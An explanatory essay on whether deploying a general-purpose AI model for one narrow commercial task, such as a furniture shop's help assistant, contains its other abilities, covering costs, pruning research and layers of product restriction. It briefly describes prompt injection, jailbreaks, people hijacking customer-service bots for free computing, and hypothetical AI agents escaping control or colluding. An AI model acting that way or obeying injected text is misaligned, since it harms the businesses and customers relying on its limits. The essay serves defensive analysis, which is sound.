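# Why general-purpose AI can spread beyond its intended commercial use, and whether narrow deployment contains its capabilities

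## The claim and the terms it uses

A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many distinct tasks competently and that companies can build into many different products. Businesses often license one for a single job. For example, an online furniture shop might want an assistant to answer questions about deliveries and returns. The shop pays a developer for access to a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and writes instructions telling it to answer questions about the shop's orders and products, be polite, and decline everything else. It connects the model to its order records, lets it issue return labels, and adds a filter that blocks off-topic replies. The same model can also write software and work through graduate-level science problems, which the shop doesn't need.

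Some abilities of general models are dangerous if misused; a model that writes working code can also help someone write malware. So it matters whether the shop's choice to use the model for one job confines its other abilities. One argument about AI risk is that it does not, or at least not well enough.

### The model and the product around it

The assistant is different from the model it runs on. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the example of ChatGPT, an AI system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components to make a usable product. The shop's assistant is also a system, and the report mentions a similar case, in which one company's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose AI. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), the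 usual arrangement uses lengthy prompts and careful control of context to restrict a model "engineered to be a powerful generalist" to a small part of its skills.

The breadth comes from how developers make these models. In pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, they expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. When the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units and store what it has learned. Developers then refine this base model. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (Bengio and colleagues mention a collection of radiological images), or they may reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The instructions, tools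 and filters for a particular product come only after this refinement.

At this last stage, the shop adds its page of instructions, which the system places in front of each customer's message without changing any weights. A product restriction here means an instruction, filter, permission or contract term that limits the uses of a system and leaves the model unchanged. Fine-tuning does alter the weights, so a shop that paid for it would have a somewhat different model from the one it licensed.

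### Narrow AI and narrow deployment

Suppose the shop also runs a small program that predicts delivery times, trained only on past deliveries. That program is narrow AI because it can do only one task, or a small family of tasks, whatever product uses it. The help assistant is an example of narrow deployment, which means offering a model, general or not, for one stated use only. A customer may find the two equally limited, but only the language model behind the assistant would be useful to someone who wanted a translation.

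Other sources define these terms differently. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) point out that counting a system's "use cases" gives inconsistent answers. The use case of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform could be "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text". They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, so a system with trillions of parameters (the learned numbers, including weights) is specialised if it offers few services. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) goes further and classes most general models as narrow, because people must re-prompt, fine-tune or retrain them whenever the context changes in a way that matters. By contrast, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts any system based on a general-purpose model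 as general-purpose.

The shop's assistant is therefore general, specialised or narrow depending on the definition. A customer can count services to see what the product offers, and an engineer can use the amount of human adaptation to judge how much work remains. But anyone who wants to know whether a narrow product contains a broad model needs separate words for the product and the model, or the definition will decide the answer in advance. Here "general-purpose" describes the breadth of the model's competence, not artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually refers to a system at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones.

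### What a model can do and what it can reach

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a competent effort to get it to. If a model answers a chemistry question badly, or declines to answer, it may still have the ability, and a better question might bring it out. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the general point that a failure in performance does not necessarily mean the competence is absent.

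An affordance is a tool, permission or connection that lets a system act on the world. The shop's assistant has two, access to order records and the power to issue return labels. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, use the idea to split capability three ways:

- Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, loaded on no computer, still has them.
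- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system that can browse the web in principle cannot do so without an internet connection.
- Reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do with affordances it could get for itself from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can do so if it can browse its way to a calculator.

On this account, adding or removing affordances leaves absolute capabilities constant and changes the other two. If the shop took away the return-label tool, the assistant could no longer issue labels, but the model itself would be unchanged. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that cannot use its ability to communicate by email because it lacks access to the infrastructure for sending it.

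Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that instructions and databases can add to a model's abilities as well as restrict them. A model with no skill at attacking computer networks might gain some if its instructions contained the manual for an attack tool. A system can therefore have capabilities that its model alone lacks, and a test of the model alone could miss them.

### Two senses of "general"

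Economists used the phrase "general purpose" in their own sense long before language models. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1995, applied it to a kind of influential technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, restate the 1995 version's three criteria for a general purpose technology. First, a wide range of industries can use it as an input (general applicability). Second, its performance or efficiency improves fast, driven by spending from the industries that use it (technological dynamism). Third, it gives those industries stronger reasons to innovate themselves (innovational complementarities).

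All three concern a technology's place in the economy. The electric dynamo, one of the standard examples, only turns motion into current, but it is called general because many industries found a use for that current. The generality that matters to the shop is the range of tasks a language model can do. A model may have very broad abilities and no economic reach if its developer has finished training it but shown it to nobody.

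Vannuccini and Prytkova thought it premature to call AI a general purpose technology, and likened it to infrastructure, a large technical system still in the making. They were using the economist's sense of the term, so someone could accept their conclusion without doubting that a given model can do many things. They also described the neural networks of the time as tied, with rare exceptions, to the task they perform. That description does not fit today's general-purpose models, which carry out a wide range of tasks. Confusing the two senses could lead someone to infer, wrongly, that because AI is in use in every industry, each model in use could do every industry's work.

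### An early statement

Before today's models existed, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, linked the range of tasks an AI system can learn to its spread through the economy. They observed that narrow AI often needs major modification or a complete redesign before it can take on a new task. A system that could learn many kinds of task without extensive re-engineering would make it much cheaper and more profitable to replace human labour. As machines took over the easy tasks, the remaining ones would require flexibility that narrow systems lack, increasing the incentive to build general ones. Even if the first such system were expensive to develop, copies would be cheap, so it could spread quickly. They acknowledged that the need to train systems for some jobs would slow adoption.

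They were writing about hypothetical AGI, and they say their sharp division between narrow AI and AGI is a simplification. Today's models fall somewhere between the two. But the economic half of the reasoning doesn't require human-level ability, only that adapting an existing system to the next job is cheaper than building a new one.

A year later, the blog series *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) turned to confinement. It argued that if one cautious group builds an AI and contains it, that may help little when another group later releases its own, and that competition gives businesses a reason to grant their systems more autonomy. Sotala expected this pressure to appear while systems were "still comfortably narrow". He concluded that confinement methods, even ones known to work, are not sufficient for safety. He had in mind AIs that act autonomously, and in one of his scenarios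 the AI itself escapes. The argument about commercial products does not require this, because people can spread the capabilities themselves by taking a model built into one product and using it, or one like it, for something else.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Firms often serve single tasks with general models, as the furniture shop does.
2. Restricting the product leaves the model's abilities in place. The shop's instructions and filters change what customers receive, and the weights stay as they were.
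3. Ability gained for one domain often extends to others. The technical word is transfer, an improvement on tasks in one domain that comes from training in another.
4. People and firms have the means and the motive to use the model elsewhere. This is repurposing: putting a model or system to a use other than its intended purpose, the use for which its provider says it is meant. (The EU's AI Act gives "intended purpose" a legal definition.)
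5. Comparable ability soon reaches actors whom the restriction does not bind. Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability to more developers and users, whereas adoption is the spread of its actual use. A rival may train a similar model from scratch. It may also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Or a developer may release an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

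The argument can hold even if some of these premises are false. If a model keeps its abilities and people have the means and motive to get at them, restricting one product does not contain those abilities, even if no other developer catches up. If comparable models soon reach people outside the restriction, the ability spreads even when the shop's own restrictions work perfectly. The premise about transfer addresses the objection that developers could simply train each model to be good at one thing. How often firms choose general models determines how common the situation is.

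The conclusion drawn from the premises has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that narrow deployment is not sufficient containment, where containment means keeping people from using or obtaining a capability beyond set limits. The strong version is that narrow deployment gives no protection. Writers easily shift from one to the other, but the two need very different evidence. A single reliable way around a restriction is enough to show that it does not contain a capability. To show that the restriction gives no protection, one would have to show that it stops no careless user, never delays a determined one, and removes no tool that mattered. The point about affordances already counts against the strong version. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring about a civilisational disaster, accepts that general-purpose AI can connect learned capabilities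 to action across many tasks, and also that restricted permissions can limit what a system does.

The difference hardly matters for everyday harms, since restrictions that prevent most bad answers about refunds prevent most of the damage. It matters for catastrophic risk, a term Sotala and Yampolskiy use only for worldwide harm that kills at least ten million people, because even one success is too many. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction stops 99 of every 100 serious attempts at misuse, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 per cent after ten attempts, 63 per cent after a hundred, and 95 per cent after three hundred. The restriction gives real protection against a few attempts but is poor containment if there are many. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly require any proposal about AGI to ensure that most systems, perhaps nearly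 all, are either safe from the start or prevented from doing considerable harm.

A government that mistakes narrow deployment for containment might rely only on a company's terms of use to prevent attempts to misuse a dangerous ability, while one that considers it worthless might give up easy restrictions that keep such attempts few and slow. The value of restricting any one product also depends on what is available elsewhere, which is why Bengio and colleagues define the marginal risk of a release as the risk it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies.

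Neither conclusion implies that a catastrophe will follow. A catastrophe would require that some of these abilities could cause harm on that scale, and that a person or system used them to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* states that the link between general capabilities and action "does not establish an existential outcome".

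## Why a single business task is often given to a general model

The furniture shop also gets email, and it wants software to sort each message into one of twelve folders, such as late delivery, damaged item or refund. A narrow model can do this narrow task. The shop could pay someone to build one, or it could write a page of instructions for the general model it already licenses. The first premise of the argument is that firms often choose the general model for jobs like this, most obviously because of cost.

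### Building a classifier or writing instructions

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. To build one, the shop needs a few thousand past messages labeled with the right folder, a specialist to train the model and connect it to the mail system, and a test on messages that were not in the training set. With a general model, the shop can skip most of the labeling because the developer has already trained a model that can read an email, but the shop still has to check the results. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

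| Illustrative cost | Narrow classifier | Instructions for a general model |
|---|---|---|
| Marking 6,000 messages (two people, 30 seconds per message each, $20 an hour) | $2,000 | none |
| Building or writing, at $500 a day | 16 days, $8,000 | 1 day, $500 |
| Validation, at $500 a day | 4 days, $2,000 | 3 days, $1,500 |
| Total before the first message | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Running cost per 1,000 messages | $0.10 | $2.10 |

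The classifier costs $10,000 more to set up and saves $2 on every thousand messages, so it pays for itself after five million messages. At 10,000 messages a month, that takes almost 42 years. A large marketplace with a million messages a month would recover the extra cost in five months.

Cheaper general models make the break-even point harder to reach. In *The Case for Specialized AI*, an article from the investment firm Contrary, Chen and Burch (2026) quote a price of $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 nano, an inexpensive OpenAI model. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads.) If a message and its instructions came to 1,000 tokens, the model could read a thousand messages for ten cents. That equals the running cost of the hypothetical classifier, so the shop would never recover its extra $10,000.

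The table assumes that both options sort equally well. They may not, and a small difference in accuracy can easily matter more than the price of each message. Suppose the general model misfiled 5 per cent of messages and the classifier 2 per cent, and each mistake cost the shop 50 cents of someone's time. At 10,000 messages a month, the classifier would save $150 a month in mistakes and $20 in running costs, and would pay for itself in just under five years.

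The general model's advantage grows when the shop adds a second task. If the shop also wants to draft replies or translate complaints from French, the narrow approach requires new examples, new training and another $12,000 or so for each task, while the general model needs another page of instructions. Even adding a thirteenth folder, for assembly problems, would mean marking more messages and retraining the classifier, whereas the general model would need one more sentence in its instructions. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that this saving would lead systems able to learn many tasks to spread through the economy.

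### Who pays for the breadth

The shop can start for $2,000 because the developer has already paid for the model's general ability. Chen and Burch put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million, and of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. A furniture shop would not spend that much on its mail, but a developer can spread the cost over all its customers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applies the same reasoning to fleets of AI agents such as self-driving cars. If N copies share one training process, each copy bears 1/N of the cost. Since another copy costs little, the developer has a strong reason to sell the same model for as many jobs as possible.

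Companies that sell AI also have financial reasons to offer general models, whether or not a customer needs one. According to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, companies had invested an estimated $57 billion in the cloud infrastructure that hosts large models, designed to answer many different requests with one generalist model. Investors expect a return within three to four years. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that software companies also gain from connecting their products, because each becomes more valuable to people who use the others. This encourages them to offer all-in-one packages. Microsoft's 365 suite, for instance, helped the company promote its AI assistant.

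### Whether narrow training can produce a strong model

Even a firm that can afford a narrow model might find that it performs worse than a general one. Developers have observed that models improve in a regular way as they grow and train on more data of all sorts, a pattern known as scaling laws. El-Mhamdi and colleagues favour specialised systems, but they also give a statistical argument for general ones that may partly explain this pattern. It rests on Stein's paradox, which applies when estimating three or more separate quantities from noisy data. A method that pools all the data has a lower expected total error (measured as the sum of squared errors) than estimating each quantity from its own data, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated.

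The guarantee covers only the total error, and the error on any one quantity can rise, so a business that cares about a single task cannot count on a benefit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result does not account for the cost of computation and assumes all the data are safe to learn from. In practice, the more sources a developer pools, the more chances an attacker has to plant misleading examples.

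In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested when a neural network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone. They built an artificial task in which some skills depend on simpler ones.

The task uses strings of ones and zeros. The correct answer is 1 if certain positions in the string contain an odd number of ones, and 0 if they contain an even number. Mathematicians call this the parity of those positions. Switches at the start of the string determine which positions count. Take a tiny version with two switches and the digits 1, 0, 1, 1:

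- Switch A selects the first two digits. They contain a single one, so the answer is 1.
- Switch B selects the last two digits. They contain two ones, so the answer is 0.
- With both switches on, all four digits count. They contain three ones, so the answer is 1.

The network trains only on strings and answers, so it has to learn which positions belong to which switch. A network that can already do A and B can solve the combined task more easily, by taking the parity of its two earlier answers. Those answers were 1 and 0, which contain an odd number of ones, so the combined answer is 1.

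The main experiment had four switches, each selecting four of 64 digits, so the composite task, with all four switches on, depended on 16 digits. Because the task is to compute parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 digits still does no better than chance. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four digits from 64, and nearly 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, and another 40 on the composite task alone. Twenty-seven of the networks trained on the mixture learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically needing no more than 200 million. None of the networks trained only on the composite task learned it.

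The proposed explanation is that the first layer of the network works out the parity for each switch and the next layer combines the four results, so the network never has to find all 16 digits at once. Results from networks with one layer of internal units, where splitting the task this way is harder, gave the idea some support. Only 19 of 40 succeeded, and those took longer. Widening that layer until the network had about as many parameters as the two-layer version did not help; 16 of 40 succeeded.

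For this task, a network needed broader training to learn a narrow skill in a reasonable time. The same could be true of the shop's work if answering a question about a late refund depends on simpler skills such as reading dates, doing sums and working out what an annoyed customer means. Michaud and colleagues suspect that such effects help explain why general models do so well at narrow, valuable tasks. But they describe their task as "fairly contrived" and do not know whether real tasks show effects as strong. They also point out that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text.

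The experiment also involved only modest breadth, since the networks needed just the four component skills. A developer who knew which simple skills a business task requires could perhaps teach those and leave out unrelated subjects such as Roman history. But nobody has a list of the skills needed to answer customers, and training on everything is a way to cover them without knowing what they are.

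### Cutting a general model down

If breadth is mainly useful during training, a firm could start with a general model and remove what the task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, or deleting parts of a network. They scored each internal unit by how much its removal changed the network's error on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the lowest-scoring units first.

Researchers took parity networks that had learned two separate families of skills and pruned them to keep one family and remove the other. Performance on the wanted skills fell quickly during pruning, but a little extra training could restore it. In many networks, extra training could also restore part of the unwanted family, because both families used some of the same units. The amount of overlap varied between networks, depending on their random starting points.

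An added step worked better. Before pruning, the researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed the weights of whole units towards zero. They could then prune harder, and in the example they report they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. (Removing one dangerous ability while keeping the rest of a large model intact is a different problem.)

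Their next narrow task was recognising the even digits in a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started with a network that could read all ten digits and compared four ways of making a small network that was at least 97 per cent accurate: training from scratch, distillation from the larger network, and two forms of pruning. For a network of a given size, both forms of pruning needed less data than the other two methods. Pruning also produced networks that met the accuracy target with fewer than 25 internal units, which the other methods could not reliably do.

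The last comparison used language models, and the narrow task was predicting the text of Python programs. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and trained what was left on Python files. They compared the result with models trained from scratch and with models distilled from a Llama model about eight times as large. Pruning gave better results for a given size and amount of data. They call this finding tentative, partly because they had not tuned the settings of the language models. The comparison also leaves out the data and computing used to train Llama, so it assumes that someone else has already trained the general model.

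Surprisingly, deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores for Python. Targeted pruning was ahead at first, but extra training closed the gap. In one case, when the targeted version had recovered the original model's prediction error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned version was at 1.301. If the model's Python ability were located in a particular set of units, we would expect targeted pruning to keep its lead. Michaud and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the relevant features are spread widely through the network.

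The researchers did not test what else the pruned digit and language networks could still do, and they list this among the paper's limitations. This is the most important gap for containment. A model pruned for Python might have lost its knowledge of chemistry or kept much of it, and we can't tell which from its size. The researchers did check the parity networks and found that they sometimes kept unwanted skills.

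How well this approach can work depends on what general ability consists of, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, engineers should in principle be able to transfer the few that a task needs into a small model. If it instead relies on a single method of reasoning for everything, a narrow model that performs the task equally well may be very hard to make.

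### Harmless tasks that need broad ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, think narrow systems cannot do some jobs that appear narrow. *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, an undated page on their website If Anyone Builds It, discusses a suggestion they heard from senior people in the field, that a company build an extraordinarily persuasive AI and use it only to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. The system would only talk, and would not need a robot or a biology laboratory.

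Yudkowsky and Soares object on ethical grounds to using an AI to persuade politicians, and they also argue that the task is not narrow. Politicians would be on their guard against an AI that was famous for changing people's minds. To succeed anyway, it would have to predict many possible reactions to its words and find the words that would produce a very unlikely one. On their account, an AI that can do this must be able to think at least the thoughts that people can think. Developers also train such systems instead of designing each part, so they cannot limit that ability to predicting people. Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone who trains an AI to drive red cars very well should not be surprised when it also drives blue ones.

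They also connect generality with economic value. Computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s without transforming the economy, and ChatGPT, rather than the chess computer Deep Blue, made people expect a big change. They also complain that proposals of this kind keep shifting, because people describe the AI as confined to a small domain, such as proving mathematical statements, when they discuss its safety, but as free to change the world when they discuss its benefits.

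Strong specialised systems are evidence against a broad version of this argument. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, yet the system cannot hold a conversation. Similarly, a driving system can steer through traffic without being able to write software. So a task can be difficult and valuable without requiring general ability, and Deep Blue is a poor example of what narrow systems can achieve.

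Protein prediction and driving involve less of the world than persuasion does. A protein predictor takes in a sequence and returns a structure, which researchers can check against laboratory measurements. A conversation, however, can be about anything. Driving is in between. Drexler gives the example of children chasing balls, which is common in playgrounds but rare on roads, so a system that had learned only from roads might model it badly.

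The comparison with red and blue cars is also less helpful than it looks, since the two tasks differ only in paint colour. It gives no reason to think that the same system could fly an aeroplane, and experiments are needed to find out how different two tasks are. The persuasion example concerns a superhuman ability to persuade people who are resisting, which is much more than explaining a refund requires.

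Part of the argument applies to the furniture shop, whose customers misremember their order numbers, write in several languages, and ask whether a sofa will fit round the bend in their stairs. A narrow model is a realistic option for sorting their messages into twelve folders, because the shop can list the folders in advance, but it is much less realistic for writing the replies.

### The case for many bounded systems

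Drexler expected AI to develop in the opposite direction. He argued that even extremely advanced AI could consist of many services with limited tasks, such as translation, driving or engineering design, with no single agent that does everything. He called this comprehensive AI services. Together, the services would be as general as any AGI, because some of them would develop new services on request. He reasoned that customers want specific things, such as a car that drives or a theorem with a proof, and that no one service needs every competence. He thought it implausible that training a single undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. Engineers can also test separate components one at a time and use some to check others.

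For tasks that people can put into text, the industry has mostly chosen general models over specialized ones. Michaud and colleagues observe that the most competent systems in any one domain are now general. Companies build products out of many components, as Drexler predicted, but the main component is often a general model.

Drexler anticipated that a bounded task might require unbounded knowledge. To translate well, a system has to know about sport, technical subjects and human motives, although it only turns one piece of text into another. He found this reassuring because it meant that broad knowledge need not lead to broad behaviour. But this describes how the system behaves when people use it for translation, and anyone with access to the underlying model could still put its knowledge to other uses. Drexler accepted that AI services could empower bad actors and that people could use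 them to build dangerous agents.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, recommend keeping AI agents narrow for safety reasons. They worry that agents could escape human control, which they think requires intelligence, goals and affordances together. Developers can limit an agent's intelligence by training it on a restricted set of data for one task, or by distilling it from a generalist. Narrow systems already exist for medicine, science and driving, and Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe to operate if their limited capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough. They would also restrict each agent's affordances to its own domain. They do not claim that this removes the risk, partly because several narrow AIs might collude.

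A distilled model of this kind could give the shop a product that lacks the unwanted abilities, which a page of instructions cannot do. Their absence would need testing, as with the pruned networks. The developer would still have the broad model, even if the shop did not, because it has to be trained before anyone can distil from it.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their case for specialised modules on security and sound engineering. A model with more parameters gives attackers more room to hide examples that corrupt its training. A model that accepts longer inputs gives more scope for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Engineers can study each specialised module closely and give it only the permissions its job requires. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does one thing, researchers have been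 able to examine it thoroughly, and it is now part of virtually all complex software.

### Small models and specialised chips

Cost can also favour smaller models, as it does for the marketplace with a million messages a month. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues the same for agents, which are software that calls a language model repeatedly to carry out the steps of a job. It defines a small language model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds quickly enough for one user. In 2025 that included most models with fewer than ten billion parameters. By its estimate, running a model with seven billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and fine-tuning takes only a few hours of processor time.

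Most steps in an agent's work are repetitive and require exactly the right reply format more than good conversation. The paper therefore proposes using small models by default and calling a large one only for steps that need it. A firm could also record the large model's work on a step and use it to train a small replacement. As evidence that small models are good enough, the paper cites an eight-billion-parameter Salesforce model that did better than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at operating software tools.

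This position paper has a commercial connection to the chip company NVIDIA. It gives an NVIDIA website for correspondence, and NVIDIA developed two of the model families it praises. It does present the main objection, that scaling laws favour the larger of two models from the same generation on any task that uses general language. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that also supports small models, lists practical problems. A small model can overfit to narrow records of past work, so it does well on similar cases and worse on new ones. The software that chooses between the small and large models can also choose wrongly.

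A small model can still be general. Many of those in the position paper's list can follow varied instructions, write code and reason about everyday situations, and firms would normally fine-tune one of them to make an expert model. If firms switched to small models, each product would contain a less capable model, possibly with less ability to do harm, but many of these models could still do a wide range of things.

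Computing hardware is a precedent for a move back to specialisation. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2023) describes the cycle that made general-purpose processors dominant, in which better products enlarged the market and the added sales paid for further improvements. The cycle weakened when chipmakers could no longer double the number of transistors on a chip at the old pace (Moore's law), or rely on smaller transistors to use proportionately less power (Dennard scaling). Thompson and Spanuth see computing splitting into a "fast lane" of applications that get powerful specialised processors and a "slow lane" of applications left with general ones.

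Something similar could happen to AI models if progress in general ones slowed. At present, a firm that spends a year building a narrow model has to compete with next year's general model, which discourages firms from trying. The precedent is an imperfect guide, though, because specialised technology in one layer can support general technology in the layer above. Many of the specialised processors now in use train and run general models.

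### What firms buy

Chen and Burch report that, as of January 2026, the "overwhelming majority" of AI companies have become wrappers, meaning thin interfaces on top of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other developers. They write that 73 companies launched functionally identical tools for chatting with PDF documents in a single week. Their article is an investment firm's case for putting money into specialised products, and it doesn't count how many businesses buy each kind of model. Some of its statistics also need care, because it gives the same figures, a fall from 46 to 37 per cent, for both enterprise use of AI and the share of Americans who use generative AI at work.

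The article is more useful for its examples of specialised AI. Harvey, which makes an assistant for lawyers, worked with OpenAI to train custom models on case law, and its product makes 30 to 1,500 model calls per query. In surveys at large law firms, lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this doesn't show how Harvey would compare with the general models of 2026. Med-PaLM 2, which Google adapted from its general language model PaLM 2, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

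In both cases a developer took a general model and added training, data and rules for one profession. Michaud and colleagues likewise say that domain-specific models are typically fine-tuned general models, with some notable exceptions. A business that pays for specialised AI may therefore be getting a general model with additions. How well the product confines that model's other abilities then depends on those additions.

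## What a product restriction limits and what it leaves in place

The argument's second premise is that restricting a product leaves the model's abilities in place. This is true of the weights by definition, but how often people get at the restricted abilities, and how much harm they can do when they succeed, depend heavily on the kind of restriction.

### The layers between the model and the customer

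The shop's page of instructions is the layer closest to the model. These instructions, which the customer can't see, change which requests the model answers. But the model has to interpret them, just as it interprets the customer's message, and nothing outside the model enforces them. *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue*, an April 2026 Fast Company article, contrasts this with traditional software, which has fixed rules. A language model responds to context, so a company can hardly anticipate every phrase a determined user might try. Security specialists use the term prompt injection for input that overrides a system's instructions.

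Some companies also tie the assistant to a collection of approved answers. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes a bank whose collection had grown to 15,000 articles, too many to be useful, so the bank assigned 50 of its best service staff to rewrite the answers over three months. This work can make replies more reliable, but it doesn't remove whatever else the model learned in training.

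A topic filter is a separate program that checks the customer's message, the reply, or both, and blocks anything that looks off-topic. It works whether or not the model follows its instructions, but it misses some off-topic messages and blocks some legitimate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop receives 10,000 messages a month, 100 of them off-topic, and that its filter catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly blocking 1 per cent of the rest. Five off-topic messages get through, and 99 real customers get no answer. A stricter setting might catch 99 of the 100 off-topic messages but block 5 per cent of the rest, so the shop would turn away 396 more customers to stop four more off-topic messages. Most shops would choose the looser setting. Wrongful blocking may explain why Virgin Money's customer-service chatbot objected to the word "virgin" in 2025. CX Foundation reports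 that a member of staff later wrote that the bot was due for improvements.

Tool permissions determine which actions the model can take, and ordinary software can enforce them. Before the shop's server issues a return label, it can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that it was delivered less than 30 days ago, and that it doesn't already have a label. These conditions are exact, and nothing said in the conversation affects them. If a label costs the shop $60, a customer with two recent orders can cost it at most $120 in labels, whatever they persuade the model to attempt. Instructing the model to issue labels only when appropriate would not guarantee that limit.

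Network access is an unusually broad tool permission because one connection leads to many services. Without it, the assistant can still explain anything it learned in training, but it can't find out whether a courier is on strike today. A connection lets it look up what it doesn't know and, if it can also submit forms or send messages, act on other people's systems. The shop can allow a short list of sites, such as the courier's tracking page, and block the rest. An open connection greatly enlarges what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable capabilities, much more than the short list does, because the assistant may find further tools online.

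Usage limits cap how much one person can get from an assistant, for example by setting a maximum number of tokens per answer. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a commentary on people who use service bots for free computing, mentions such caps and extra AI checks as remedies, but suggests that companies might do better to ignore these users and focus on their customers. A cap makes the assistant a poor tool for writing a large program, but it does little to prevent a harmful answer as short as an ordinary reply about refunds.

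Identity checks affect who can use a product. A login that requires a real order number keeps out most people who have never bought anything, while an open sign-up form admits nearly anyone. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate from the head of the payments company Stripe that one in six new sign-ups at AI firms comes from someone stealing tokens to resell or to use in other crimes. Stripe sees many such sign-ups, but it also sells fraud protection. The estimate covers AI firms, not furniture shops, but it suggests that many people will open accounts under false pretences when they can gain from it. Developers can also vet their business customers and may offer some models only to selected partners.

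Contract terms give a company grounds to close an account or sue, but they don't technically block any use. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports lawyers' views on a programmer who said he had built a coding tool on top of the service bot of Chipotle, a restaurant chain. Chipotle denies that its bot could write code at all. The company's terms forbid users to alter its services except as needed for their "intended purpose". One attorney thought a prosecution for computer crime highly unlikely, since the bot was free and open to the public, and compared the programmer's conduct to taking too many cheese samples at Costco. A law professor saw a possible claim for breach of the terms but thought the damages would be hard to quantify. She was more worried that the programmer had publicly invited others to do the same with other companies' bots, which could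 help prove intent.

### The shop's assistant with and without tools

Suppose a visitor asks the shop's assistant for a Python program unrelated to furniture. In the simpler of two set-ups, the assistant can only produce text. In the other, it also has tools to look up orders, issue return labels and read the web. The shop could apply the layers as follows.

| Layer | No tools | Access to orders and the web |
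|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Decline anything unrelated to the shop | Also look up only this customer's orders |
| Topic filter | Blocks most off-topic messages and replies | Also checks text from web pages |
| Tool permissions | Nothing to restrict | Server releases only the logged-in customer's orders, with one label per order |
| Network access | None | Courier's tracking page and the shop's own site |
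| Usage limits | Maximum length of answer, messages per day | Also a maximum number of lookups |
| Identity check | None, so any visitor can ask | Login with an order number |
| Contract terms | Forbid unrelated use | Also forbid seeking other people's data |

The model can write the Python program in every row of both columns. If the instructions and the filter work, the visitor gets a refusal in either set-up. If both fail, the visitor to the tool-free assistant gets a program, perhaps a short one because of the usage limit, and the shop pays for the tokens. In the set-up with tools, the same failure could also expose a stranger's address or send out labels that customers have no right to, depending on the permissions. A server that releases only the logged-in customer's orders will still do so after the model stops following its instructions, but a server that releases any order the model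 requests will not protect other customers' orders.

Official guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre makes a similar distinction. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* warns companies with customer-facing chatbots about manipulated replies and leaks of operational details. For assistants with access to email, files or business systems, it warns of exposed data and unauthorised actions. It also notes that text in a document can alter an assistant's replies. Once the shop's assistant can read the open web, people who have never visited the shop may be able to influence it through pages they have written, and checking customers' identities would not stop them.

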